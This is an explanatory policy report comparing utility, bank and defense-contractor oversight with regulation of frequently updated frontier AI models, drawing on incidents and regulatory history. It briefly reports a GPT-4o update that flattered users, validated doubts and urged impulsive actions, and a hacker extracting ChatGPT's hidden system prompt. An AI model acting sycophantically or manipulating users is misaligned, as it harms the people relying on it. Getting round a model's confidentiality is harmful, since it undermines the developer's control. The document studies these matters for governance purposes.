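# Whether oversight built for utilities and banks fits AI models that are updated continuously

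## How utilities, banks and defense contractors are overseen, and the case against copying it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build such models, sell access to them, and keep changing them after release. Governments have begun to ask what these companies should have to report, what they should need permission for, and who should be able to stop them. Governments could draw on the laws under which officials already approve, inspect, audit and punish other companies whose failures hurt the public, such as electricity suppliers that cities depend on, banks whose collapse would bring down others, and manufacturers that build weapons with public money.

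Critics doubt that the same tools would work on AI. They think the tools suit services that change slowly and that officials understand well, and that frontier models meet neither condition. Others answer that regulators built bank supervision for firms that move fast. People in this debate often use "utility-style regulation" to mean anything strict, so this section describes what the three regimes consist of in the United States.

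### Three regimes

State commissions oversee the private companies that supply most electricity and gas, and what they mainly control is price. A company that wants to charge more files a rate case. It lays out its costs, the commission's staff and customer groups challenge them, and the commission rules. The standard formula is

$$R = E + D + T + rB$$

where $R$ is the revenue the company may collect in a year, $E$ its operating expenses, $D$ depreciation, $T$ taxes, $B$ the value of the plant it has not yet written off, and $r$ the rate of return the commission allows. Dividing $R$ by the volume sold gives the price, hence the description in the journal American Affairs of the whole exercise as "one big division problem". A company with an allowed revenue of $500 million and sales of 5 billion kilowatt-hours charges 10 cents for each.

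A rate case commonly takes most of a year. If the commission finds that the company spent money imprudently, its main penalty is to leave that money out of the same formula, so the shareholders pay. It can also levy fines. A utility must serve everyone in its territory on published terms and may not simply stop service. It also usually needs a certificate of public need before it enters a territory or builds a large plant, which keeps rivals out. Commissions now face their traditional questions over data centers. According to Tech Policy Press' *How state utility regulators are shaping AI infrastructure deployment*, 27 states had bills pending in early 2026 on how to price and connect very large new users of power, and the disputes concern who pays for the new plant, including if the demand never comes.

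The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies oversee banks as whole institutions, even when nothing has gone wrong. Examiners have standing access to a large bank's records and staff. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* explains that they focus on whether the bank manages its risks competently, while the bank remains responsible for the risks themselves. Examiners summarize their findings in confidential ratings. The best-known scale, CAMELS, grades capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), and a poor grade can block a bank from buying another. Every year the Federal Reserve also runs a stress test on the largest banks, calculating how much of their capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) would survive a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps set how much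 capital each bank must hold.

Bank supervisors receive reports daily, weekly and quarterly, so they can raise a concern within days, though getting a bank to fix the problem may take years. Sanctions escalate from a private instruction to fix something by a certain date to public orders, fines and finally closure of the bank. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after a scandal over accounts customers had never asked for, and kept the cap until 2025.

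The government is the defense contractor's customer, and most of its power over the company comes from the contract. Auditors check whether the costs a contractor claims are real and allowable. Audits follow a bid, a bill, or the yearly claim for costs on contracts that reimburse them, and by law the auditors have a year to finish with a complete yearly claim. Other officials work at the plants or visit them to watch production and accept the goods. Security is overseen separately. A contractor needs a clearance before it can hold classified information, and its computer systems need an authorization before they can handle it. The authorization often lasts for a fixed term, and a significant change to the system requires a new review. Getting either approval can take months. The government can refuse to pay, withdraw a clearance, cancel the contract, or bar the company from new federal work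 for a period of years. A ban may put a company out of business if the government is its one big customer.

A utility commission controls a service and its price, a bank supervisor controls an institution, and a defense agency controls a contract and the sites and systems where the work happens.

### How a frontier model is made, and then changed

Making a frontier model starts with pre-training. The developer feeds a very large body of text through a neural network, which repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each error is used to adjust the weights slightly, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. This run occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Laws often define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, for example more than 10^26 operations.

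Post-training follows, and it shapes the model's behavior and skills. Reinforcement learning is an increasingly important part of it, and *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes it as learning by doing. The model makes many attempts at hard problems whose answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, and each attempt is a long chain of reasoning. Early attempts rarely succeed, but when one does, training strengthens the weights that produced it, which makes similar reasoning a little more likely next time. The same process can also make a model worse. Goldstein and Salib cite OpenAI's trouble with a sycophantic model in 2025 as a sign that too much training on users' preferences quickly does damage.

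Two other layers can change while the model's weights stay the same. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. A developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. The other is the set of tools that let the model do more than produce text, such as search the web, run code or work in a company's files. A new tool may let the model do something it could not do the day before.

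Developers can therefore keep changing a model after its release. They can resume post-training and put new weights behind the same product name, edit the prompt, or add a tool. How often they do each of these has to be measured. Companies also use models in their own work before release, a stage called internal deployment. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* raises the concern that the most serious future risks will arise at this stage, while companies still concentrate their safety tests around the launch of new models.

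### The argument against copying

The case against carrying the old tools over can be set out in four steps:

1. Approvals, inspections, audits and reports work on utilities, banks and defense contractors because what those companies do changes slowly, is open to inspection and has known risks.
2. Frontier models change often, are hard to inspect and pose new risks.
3. So the same tools, if governments apply them to frontier models, will come too late, miss what matters or address the wrong problem.
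4. They will also cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one, and so protect the companies that already lead.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the fullest version of the argument about speed. In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), he traced American regulation to the industrial management theory of Frederick Taylor, who wanted one enforced, standard method for every task. Wheeler argued that this kind of control worked in government largely because industry moved slowly. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, he contrasted "old utility style micromanagement" with more agile risk management. He still supports oversight and wants a new agency to do it. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he advised leaving technological specifics out of the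 rules, because they change too fast, and regulating how the technology's owners behave.

In discussing inspection, Wheeler notes that even developers often cannot tell exactly what a model is doing. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* compares frontier AI with banking and nuclear power. Banks have Value at Risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed, and nuclear engineers have core damage frequency, the estimated rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. Frontier AI has no safety measure that specialists agree on.

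*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives three reasons why frontier AI models are a distinct regulatory problem: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and the capabilities are hard to stop from spreading. It concludes that governments need safety standards, registration and reporting. The paper treats the newness of the risks as a reason to regulate, so one should be careful about treating it as a reason not to.

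Goldstein and Salib object more narrowly to government control of price and quality. Under utility-style rules, the government either sets the standard that a protected monopolist must meet or picks among companies that promise to meet it. Both approaches require someone to know what a good product will look like. Goldstein and Salib argue that in AI even the leading experts disagree about the way forward, and that the only way to learn who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. This is a strong argument against setting chatbot prices the way regulators set utility rates, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report accidents, which doesn't depend on predicting the best product.

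Wheeler compares a federal license to a moat, because a newcomer has to win over the licensing authority before it can compete for customers. Adam Thierer, writing in the *Boston Review* about internet platforms, asked whether regulators should have treated AOL or MySpace as utilities when their power looked unassailable. He thought this might have prolonged the lives of companies that competitors were about to displace. There is a precedent in telecommunications, where some markets had government-protected monopolies for nearly a century before the 1996 act opened them to competition, according to Jamison, Fischer and colleagues (2026) in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*.

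Another objection is that borrowed oversight leaves behind the laws and institutions that made it work. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that a government that relies on laws from other industries takes on a debt, much as programmers do with hasty patches. One of their examples is the proposal to copy FINRA, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers. They argue that FINRA works only because nearly a century of securities law and a government agency back it. They also describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, a restriction that ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Export controls let the government act quickly, but there was no settled process for deciding when to use them or when to stop.

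The weak point in the four steps is the word "because" in the first, since the tools of the three regimes do not all depend on the same conditions. An audit of a contractor's invoices works equally well whether the product changes every ten years or every week. A rate case needs slow change, since a price based on last year's costs has to stay roughly right until the next case. A stress test can handle a bank that trades all day, but it needs an agreed way to calculate a loss. Rapid updating therefore makes some tools unworkable without affecting others, so the argument cannot reject them all together.

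### Two replies

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organization GovAI, that supervision suits exactly those fields that regulators do not yet understand. He therefore treats the critics' premise as a reason to supervise AI. By supervision he means a right to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Whoever writes a detailed rule must know the danger in advance, whereas a supervisor can start by reading documents and questioning staff, offer informal advice, and get tougher as the evidence comes in. Wills proposes a law that would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless they submit to supervision. At first, officials would mostly collect information and spread good safety practices among developers. If serious risks emerged, they could delay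 a release, require changes, or in extreme cases revoke a license.

Supervision deals with the speed of change in AI models better than with the difficulty of inspecting them. A supervisor with access to a company's meetings and files can learn what the staff know, but cannot explain a model's behavior if the staff cannot. Discretion without agreed measures also leaves more room for arbitrary decisions and for regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the companies it oversees. Wills concedes both dangers and adds that hackers would target supervisors with access to company secrets. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can reach the goal and the goal outweighs the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and he believes frontier AI meets both conditions.

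*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar position, preferring broad principles to begin with because many safety practices are still immature and developers are best placed to improve them. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper proposes regulating the large companies that build the models, as governments do in finance and insurance, because triggers based on a model's features soon go out of date. *Certified Safe* (2024) instead supports prior approval, under which a product may not go ahead until a regulator agrees. It argues that developers go through similar stages of work, which make good checkpoints for approval, and that changes after release are a reason to want such powers.

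Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, disputes this picture of the old regimes in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026). His earlier work with Tejas Narechania, on AI as a possible natural monopoly, was the main target of Goldstein and Salib's essay. He writes that public utility law was "never a single blueprint". It has covered railroads, airlines, telephones, pipelines, grain elevators, slaughterhouses, insurance and blacksmiths who shod horses. Courts and legislators decided what belonged by family resemblance. They looked for services that many other activities rely on, usually in markets where competition works badly because one or a few firms can supply everyone or because switching is costly. Each industry then got its own regulatory tools.

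Sitaraman's list also includes banking. If he is right, the familiar contrast between rigid utility regulation and nimble bank supervision lies within one body of law, and anyone who proposes treating AI "as a utility" still has to say which tools they mean. But the goals he lists, such as reliable service, fair prices, equal treatment of customers and access for everyone, do not include keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. A tool may therefore serve its original purpose well and still do little about the risks in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

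### Four questions to ask of each tool

Since the argument succeeds or fails tool by tool, each tool needs the same examination.

1. Is it fast enough? The relevant interval runs from a change that alters the risk to the moment when officials can act on it. A proceeding that lasts a year is useless against a weekly update, and may be quite adequate for deciding whether a company should operate at all.
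2. What does it attach to? It could be a model, a particular change to a model, a company, a contract or a use. A rule that applies only above 10^26 operations of training will not notice a new system prompt.
3. Can the overseer see what matters? Officials may have every right to a company's records and still learn little, if the records do not contain the answer or if nobody in the office can interpret them.
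4. Who bears the cost? Supervised banks pay for much of their supervision through fees, and utility customers pay for rate cases in their bills. With AI the cost could also fall on users who wait longer for a repair, on a small developer that cannot afford a compliance department, or on the public when a tool is cheap and misses the danger.

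## Measuring how often, and by what routes, frontier models change

The word "update" covers changes of very different sizes, from training a new model over several months to rewriting one sentence of a system prompt. These changes differ in how long they take, who outside the company can notice them, and whether the product gets a new name. The name matters because a rule about "new models" will in practice apply to whatever a company announces as one. Frontier models change by at least seven routes.

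| Route | How long a change takes | Who outside the company can see it | New name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | Weeks or months of pre-training, then post-training | Everyone, once the company launches the model | Almost always |
| Post-training update | Varies; OpenAI shipped five major ones for a single model in about a year | Users, if behavior shifts enough or the company announces it | Often not |
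| System prompt edit | Hours | Anyone, if the company publishes its prompts | No |
| New tools or permissions | As long as ordinary software development | Users, and administrators who switch the tool on | No |
| Safety filter | Days to weeks | Users whose requests the filter blocks or diverts | Usually not |
| Serving software | One deployment, or up to two weeks across several cloud platforms | Nobody directly; users may notice worse answers | No |
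| Internal-only version | No public record | Nobody, unless the company reports it | It may have no public name |

Most of these timings come from the cases below, and other companies could be faster or slower. A new name is also weak evidence of how a model was changed, since a company can sell an existing model with further post-training under a new version number.

### A post-training update that lasted less than a week

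OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains a failed update to GPT-4o and was published a week after that update went live. In its first year in ChatGPT, GPT-4o received five major updates, mostly to its personality and helpfulness, but kept its name. For each one, staff typically tested many small adjustments to training separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

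OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had looked good individually but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept the model from flattering people. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff edited the system prompt that night to limit the problem, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in full use for roughly three days.

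Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update. OpenAI tested for severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons, only in models that might be at the frontier, and it published safety reports only for big new launches. An update to a year-old model might get neither, and OpenAI decided which category applied. It also had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

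Outsiders had little evidence to work from. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that the model so clearly had different goals from those OpenAI wanted for it. The same article reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden system prompt before and after the rollback. Comparing the two versions, he identified wording that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI attributed the flattery mainly to training. Outsiders could extract the prompt with some effort but could not examine the reward signals, so it isn't surprising that the outside explanation centered on the prompt.

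### Prompt edits at xAI

xAI, the company that builds the chatbot Grok, had trouble with Grok's instructions at least three times in 2025. On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone edited the system prompt of the account through which Grok answers posts on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI called the edit unauthorized and explained that it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began steering conversations toward "white genocide" in South Africa. Whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized edit in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

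On July 8 the same account posted antisemitic remarks. xAI traced them to an update in the code that feeds Grok its instructions, which was live for 16 hours, and stressed that the problem was independent of the underlying language model. Its staff then ran ablation experiments to find which lines were responsible. They blamed three, according to the account that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to reply to posts just like a human. If xAI is right, three lines of plain English caused the failure without any retraining. A week later xAI changed prompts again, this time to fix a problem with its newest model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model had been searching the web and had picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI posted the details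 of the fix.

After the May incident, xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This lets outsiders see changes made through the prompt, provided the published copy matches the one in use. Willison urged xAI to update the copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Few of its competitors go as far. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier systems. Anthropic published those of its Claude apps and logged the changes, but its commitment to do so did not cover the interface through which other companies build on Claude.

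Anthropic's log is also a rare record of how often a company edits its prompts. The institute counted four updates for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and one for each of five other models. That is far from constant rewriting, although the log covers only the main chat apps and leaves out tool descriptions.

### Faults in the software around the model

A model can also get worse while its weights and prompt stay the same. The software that serves the model sends each request to a suitable server, runs the weights and picks the next token. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and has to tune this software separately for each. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

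On August 5 a routing fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 25 a bad configuration caused Claude to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese words into English answers. Around the same time, engineers deployed new code for choosing tokens and removed an old workaround they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that sometimes made the software miss the most likely next token. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made the routing fault much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

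Anthropic fixed the routing 30 days after the fault began, but the fix took another two weeks to reach every cloud platform. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the complaints didn't point to one cause because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic reported worse answers but no new danger, so this was hardly an emergency for a regulator. Even with complete access to its own systems, though, the company took about a month to connect users' complaints with its engineers' changes.

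Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, this time in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to these changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers. It restored the higher default on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Engineers fixed this on April 10.
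- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

None of these changes gave an existing model a new name, although the last one shipped alongside a newly launched model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the complaints, and one of the company's remedies was to have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of the version they use to test new features. Customers noticed problems well before the company confirmed them. Fortune (2026) reported canceled subscriptions and quoted an AMD executive who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

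The faulty changes at these three companies stayed in place for between 16 hours and about a month. They came to light because the product annoyed or shocked users, who complained, and the companies then chose to explain what had happened. A change that made a model slightly better at helping someone break into a computer network would probably draw few complaints, so these cases show that quiet changes happen but not how many of them matter for safety.

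### Counting releases

Release counts are the usual evidence that AI changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

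That figure measures how soon some company overtakes the leader, which may not have changed its own model. It also counts small and large improvements equally. Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026 with 161 points against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani, but Epoch's estimates are not precise to one point. Its 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set a record in March 2025, is 142.6 to 147.3, and its interval for o3, which beat that record two weeks later, is 145.3 to 148.5. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points in seven weeks, which is less than the width of either interval. Some of the 17 changes of leader may therefore be noise.

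One company's launches are a better guide to what its regulator would face. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list six model launches from June 9 to September 28, 2026, a span of 111 days, with gaps of 6 to 39 days. There were eleven from February 5 to October 7, or one every 24 days on average. Only two of the six, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, were more capable than anything Anthropic already sold, and they came exactly twelve weeks apart. By contrast, Anthropic presented Claude Opus 5 as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price, and Claude Opus 5.5 as matching Fable 5.1 on most work. A regulator who worried only about new dangerous capabilities might have had two launches to review instead of six, and could have spent much longer on each. This assumes that a cheaper model brings no new risk, which is doubtful, since a lower price lets more people use the same abilities.

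Launch counts also miss changes made under existing model names. On July 7, Anthropic extended Claude's connection to Microsoft's office software without launching a new model. Claude could previously only search and read through the connection, but with an administrator's consent it could now also send email, change calendars and create files. The release notes for that spring also have no entry for any of the three Claude Code changes, although Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a message inside the tool.

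Fable 5 is an example of the safety-filter route. Anthropic launched it on June 9 with safeguards that divert queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access under export controls imposed by the Commerce Department. According to the newsletter Smol AI, it restored access on July 1 with updated cybersecurity safeguards. The product kept the name Fable 5, which covered both models, and adjusting the filter could change which one handled a request. A count of launches would show only one event, despite the suspension and the updated safeguards.

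### Update opacity

Even users who know that a model has changed may be unable to tell what the change means. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where a model gives a different output from its previous version for the same input, and even expert users cannot say why. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) develops the idea for AI systems in high-stakes settings such as medicine. People who work with a system learn when to trust it and where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make that experience misleading without any sign on the screen.

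Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish several ways an update can leave users uninformed or unable to respond. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change. The record may exist, but in technical documents that users never see. Or users may have the record but be unable to act on it, like a doctor with no time to read release notes during an emergency. Telling users about every change would send them many trivial notices, and stopping updates would leave the system outdated. They see the task as deciding which changes to disclose, when, and to whom.

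Their proposal starts from measurements. Before deployment, the provider chooses the dimensions that make up correct functioning, such as accuracy, security or the effectiveness of human oversight, and a way to measure each. At time $t$ the results form a list of numbers $m(t) = (m_1(t), \dots, m_n(t))$. A function $L$ sorts such lists into a small number of levels, and the system's level at time $t$ is

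$$T(t) = L(m(t)).$$

Ferrario and Hatherley's toy example considers only accuracy, which it divides into three levels with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. An update that lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.91 leaves the level unchanged, while one that lowers it to 0.89 moves the system down a level and calls for a governance response, such as a reassessment. Changes within a level may still matter to users, so further thresholds determine which users to inform and when. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer steps to a smooth scale because small fluctuations on a smooth scale could keep triggering reassessments. Steps seem to solve this problem only partly, since accuracy that hovered around 0.9 would also move the system back and forth between levels.

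The bigger difficulty is choosing which dimensions to measure. A system that reads medical scans has one purpose and a fairly clear measure of success, whereas people use a frontier model for almost anything. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the measurements it had chosen looked good but did not include sycophancy, so a level based on them would not have changed. Thresholds can reduce the number of notices, but they detect only the kinds of change that someone thought to measure beforehand. The Claude faults are a harder case still, because for several weeks Anthropic's engineers could not explain why the answers had changed, even though they knew every update the company had made.

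### Versions that never leave the company

Users' complaints exposed most of the failures above, but customers can't complain about a version that only the company's staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, studied how such systems would be treated under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress.

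Companies often run internal versions of their models with fewer safeguards, including some that comply with any request. They may also give these versions permissions that no customer gets, such as writing to the company's code or launching training runs. Kwon and Casper argue that these systems can change more continuously than public ones, because no customers depend on a stable version and no launch date forces a pause for testing. Staff can keep training a model on the company's own code, connect it to other models, or split it into variants that develop separately.

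They conclude that fixed assessment intervals will miss much of this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators a summary of the risks of internal use every quarter. The company sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with further training, new tools and new uses. By March it may be far more capable, although no single adjustment looked important enough to report. The European code relies more on events than on dates. It requires a fresh assessment when, for example, a model gains tools or uses more computing power to answer, but the developer judges whether the change is material, so the code can also miss changes that accumulate slowly.

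Their other two objections are about scope and information. The federal bill would forbid releasing a model that breaks its rules, but this ban wouldn't apply to models kept inside the company. The California and New York laws do cover models that a company uses "extensively" inside, but they don't define the word. Regulators also have trouble knowing what to ask for. The federal bill would let them demand code and weights, but they would first have to know that a particular system exists. New York requires large developers to register, but this identifies the companies and not their internal models.

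Kwon and Casper contrast public and internal systems too sharply, since GPT-4o and Claude Code also changed between launches. Their argument about accumulated changes applies to public models too, though outsiders have some chance of noticing those changes. They also offer little evidence about the speed of change. The paper interprets legal texts and uses an invented example, but gives no figures for how often any company retrains its internal models. The remedies they discuss include assessments triggered by new capabilities or uses, limits on the total computing power a system may use before it must comply, and a requirement to keep an auditable log of every modification. The log would burden companies, and regulators would need experts to interpret it, but it would also supply the missing figures on retraining.

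## Whether banks and utilities are as slow and well understood as the argument assumes

Frontier models do change often, and in ways that outsiders can easily miss. But the case against copying the old oversight tools also assumes that banks and utilities change slowly and that officials understand them well. Three examples make that assumption look doubtful, each for a different reason: a bank that grew too fast for its supervisors, a telephone network that merged with computing, and the guidance that bank regulators wrote for mathematical models.

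### A bank that tripled in size and failed in two days

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Most of this money was above the federal insurance limit, and the bank put much of it into long-term bonds. After the bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023), its main federal supervisor, reviewed its own part in the failure and found that the bank's assets had grown from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021.

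In 2022 interest rates rose, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw money. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, but California regulators closed the bank that day. Withdrawals over those two days would have totaled about 85% of its deposits. For comparison, the Federal Reserve cites an estimate that Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

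The Federal Reserve gives banks with more than $100 billion in assets a larger team of supervisors and stricter rules. While Silicon Valley Bank was still below that line, the hours scheduled for supervising it fell by over 40% from 2017 to 2020. The bank crossed the line in February 2021, but the old team stayed in charge until July to finish its yearly ratings. In May, that team rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) strong, based on examinations from the previous autumn.

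By November 2021 the new team had found six problems with how the bank managed its liquidity. The team considered a failing grade for governance, but officials decided they lacked the evidence, since their colleagues had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They also delayed the first ratings under the large-bank system by six months, to August 2022, when the bank received its first downgrade since 2017. Officials then spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement on what a bank must fix, and the bank failed before they delivered it. At the pace Anthropic launched models in 2026, it would have launched about nine in seven months.

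When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. According to the Federal Reserve's list, 15 dated from 2021 or earlier, including all six liquidity findings. Twelve of the 31 required immediate attention.

### Tools or their use

Much of the evidence suggests that the supervisors were more at fault than their tools, since they evidently knew a good deal about what was wrong. The Federal Reserve called its own approach "too deliberative". Staff said in interviews that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. When the bank failed its own liquidity stress tests, supervisors accepted its description of the shortfall as an operational matter, although the shortfall broke a regulation and they should have demanded immediate action. A federal audit by the GAO (2023) also found that regulators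 had not escalated in time. The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that anyone who read the bank's ordinary regulatory reports could see that by early March it was probably insolvent at market prices.

Even the Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington who checked the supervisors missed the problem. Every year from 2019 to 2022, they rated the San Francisco office's supervision of regional and large banks either "Strong" or "Effective".

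Some of the delay, however, was built into the rules. A bank that crossed the $100 billion threshold got long transition periods before the stricter requirements applied, and Silicon Valley Bank's first stress test by the Federal Reserve was due in 2024. Supervisors also held back before the bank reached the threshold, because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards early. Staff described the change as a "cliff effect", with too little attention below the threshold and a new team starting almost from scratch above it.

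How much the rules mattered is disputed. The Federal Reserve partly blamed its own loosening of standards in 2018 and 2019, and calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* (2023) replied that the loosening was largely unrelated to the collapse. The Federal Reserve concedes that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank. It also reviewed its own conduct with hindsight and in less than seven weeks, so its ranking of the causes deserves some caution.

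Banking has agreed measures of risk, which frontier AI lacks, but they gave false comfort about Silicon Valley Bank. One standard measure of stable funding compares a bank's "core" deposits with its assets. Silicon Valley Bank's large uninsured accounts counted as core, so its funding looked steady. The bank had also been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there, which did not reduce the risk.

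The fault seems to lie mostly in how officials used their tools, with the built-in dates giving them reasons to wait. That is a problem for Wills's case for supervising AI developers, which relies on officials getting tougher as evidence comes in. At Silicon Valley Bank, they were slow to do so even though evidence had been coming in for years. The bank's case also suggests caution about thresholds such as 10^26 training operations. If officials pay little attention below the threshold and need a year to get organized above it, a fast-growing AI company could pass through its most dangerous period before close supervision begins. The Federal Reserve concluded that supervision should intensify "at the right pace" as a firm grows, with more continuity between the regimes for smaller and larger firms and extra attention to rapid growth whatever the firm's size.

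### Drawing a line around the telephone network

Telephone companies were utilities, and regulators set their rates by a formula like the one for electricity. Once companies began connecting computers to telephone lines, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide which of the resulting services to regulate, which it did in three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries.

Cannon (2003) explains in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* that in Computer I the FCC sorted computers by technology. Computers that ran the network were "pure communications", and those at the ends of the lines were "pure data processing". The FCC continued to regulate only communications, and it required a telephone company that also sold data processing to keep the two businesses strictly separate.

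After opening a second inquiry in 1976, the FCC gave up classifying activities by the kind of processing involved. The D.C. Circuit (1982), the appeals court that reviewed the new rules, recounted in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* that the two technologies had become so intertwined that the FCC could find no "enduring line of demarcation".

In Computer II, decided in 1980, the FCC classified services by what the customer was buying. Basic service carried a customer's information, and companies had to offer it to everyone on equal terms and at published rates. Enhanced services did more with the information, such as storing or processing it, and the FCC left them free of utility regulation. An engineer who worked on the wording recalls in Marcus Spectrum's *Net neutrality* that a colleague's draft began "with an air of finality". He pointed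 out that the first inquiry had failed because technology changed.

Computer III kept the division between basic and enhanced service but changed the rules for enforcing it. Cannon concludes that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success, because the companies that built data services did not need a utility's permission or a regulator's approval of their prices. The old network was still a regulated monopoly, which helped them because it had to carry their traffic on the same terms as anyone else's.

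This suggests to regulators writing AI rules that a category based on how a system is built, such as a training-compute threshold, can go out of date while officials are still applying it. A category based on what a service does is more likely to survive a redesign. For example, "can send email from a user's account" applies equally well whether the ability comes from a new model or from a new permission given to an old one.

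### What the delays cost

Computer II also had a drawback. It let telephone companies sell enhanced services, but AT&T had to keep them structurally separate from its ordinary telephone business. This was because the rate formula lets a company recover its costs from captive telephone customers, so the company can hide a new venture's costs among those of telephone service and undercut its rivals. In 1981 AT&T asked for an exception so that it could run voice mail through the same switches that connected calls, and the FCC refused. The court that broke up AT&T then barred the local telephone companies from information services altogether and did not lift the ban until 1988. They began selling voice mail in 1990.

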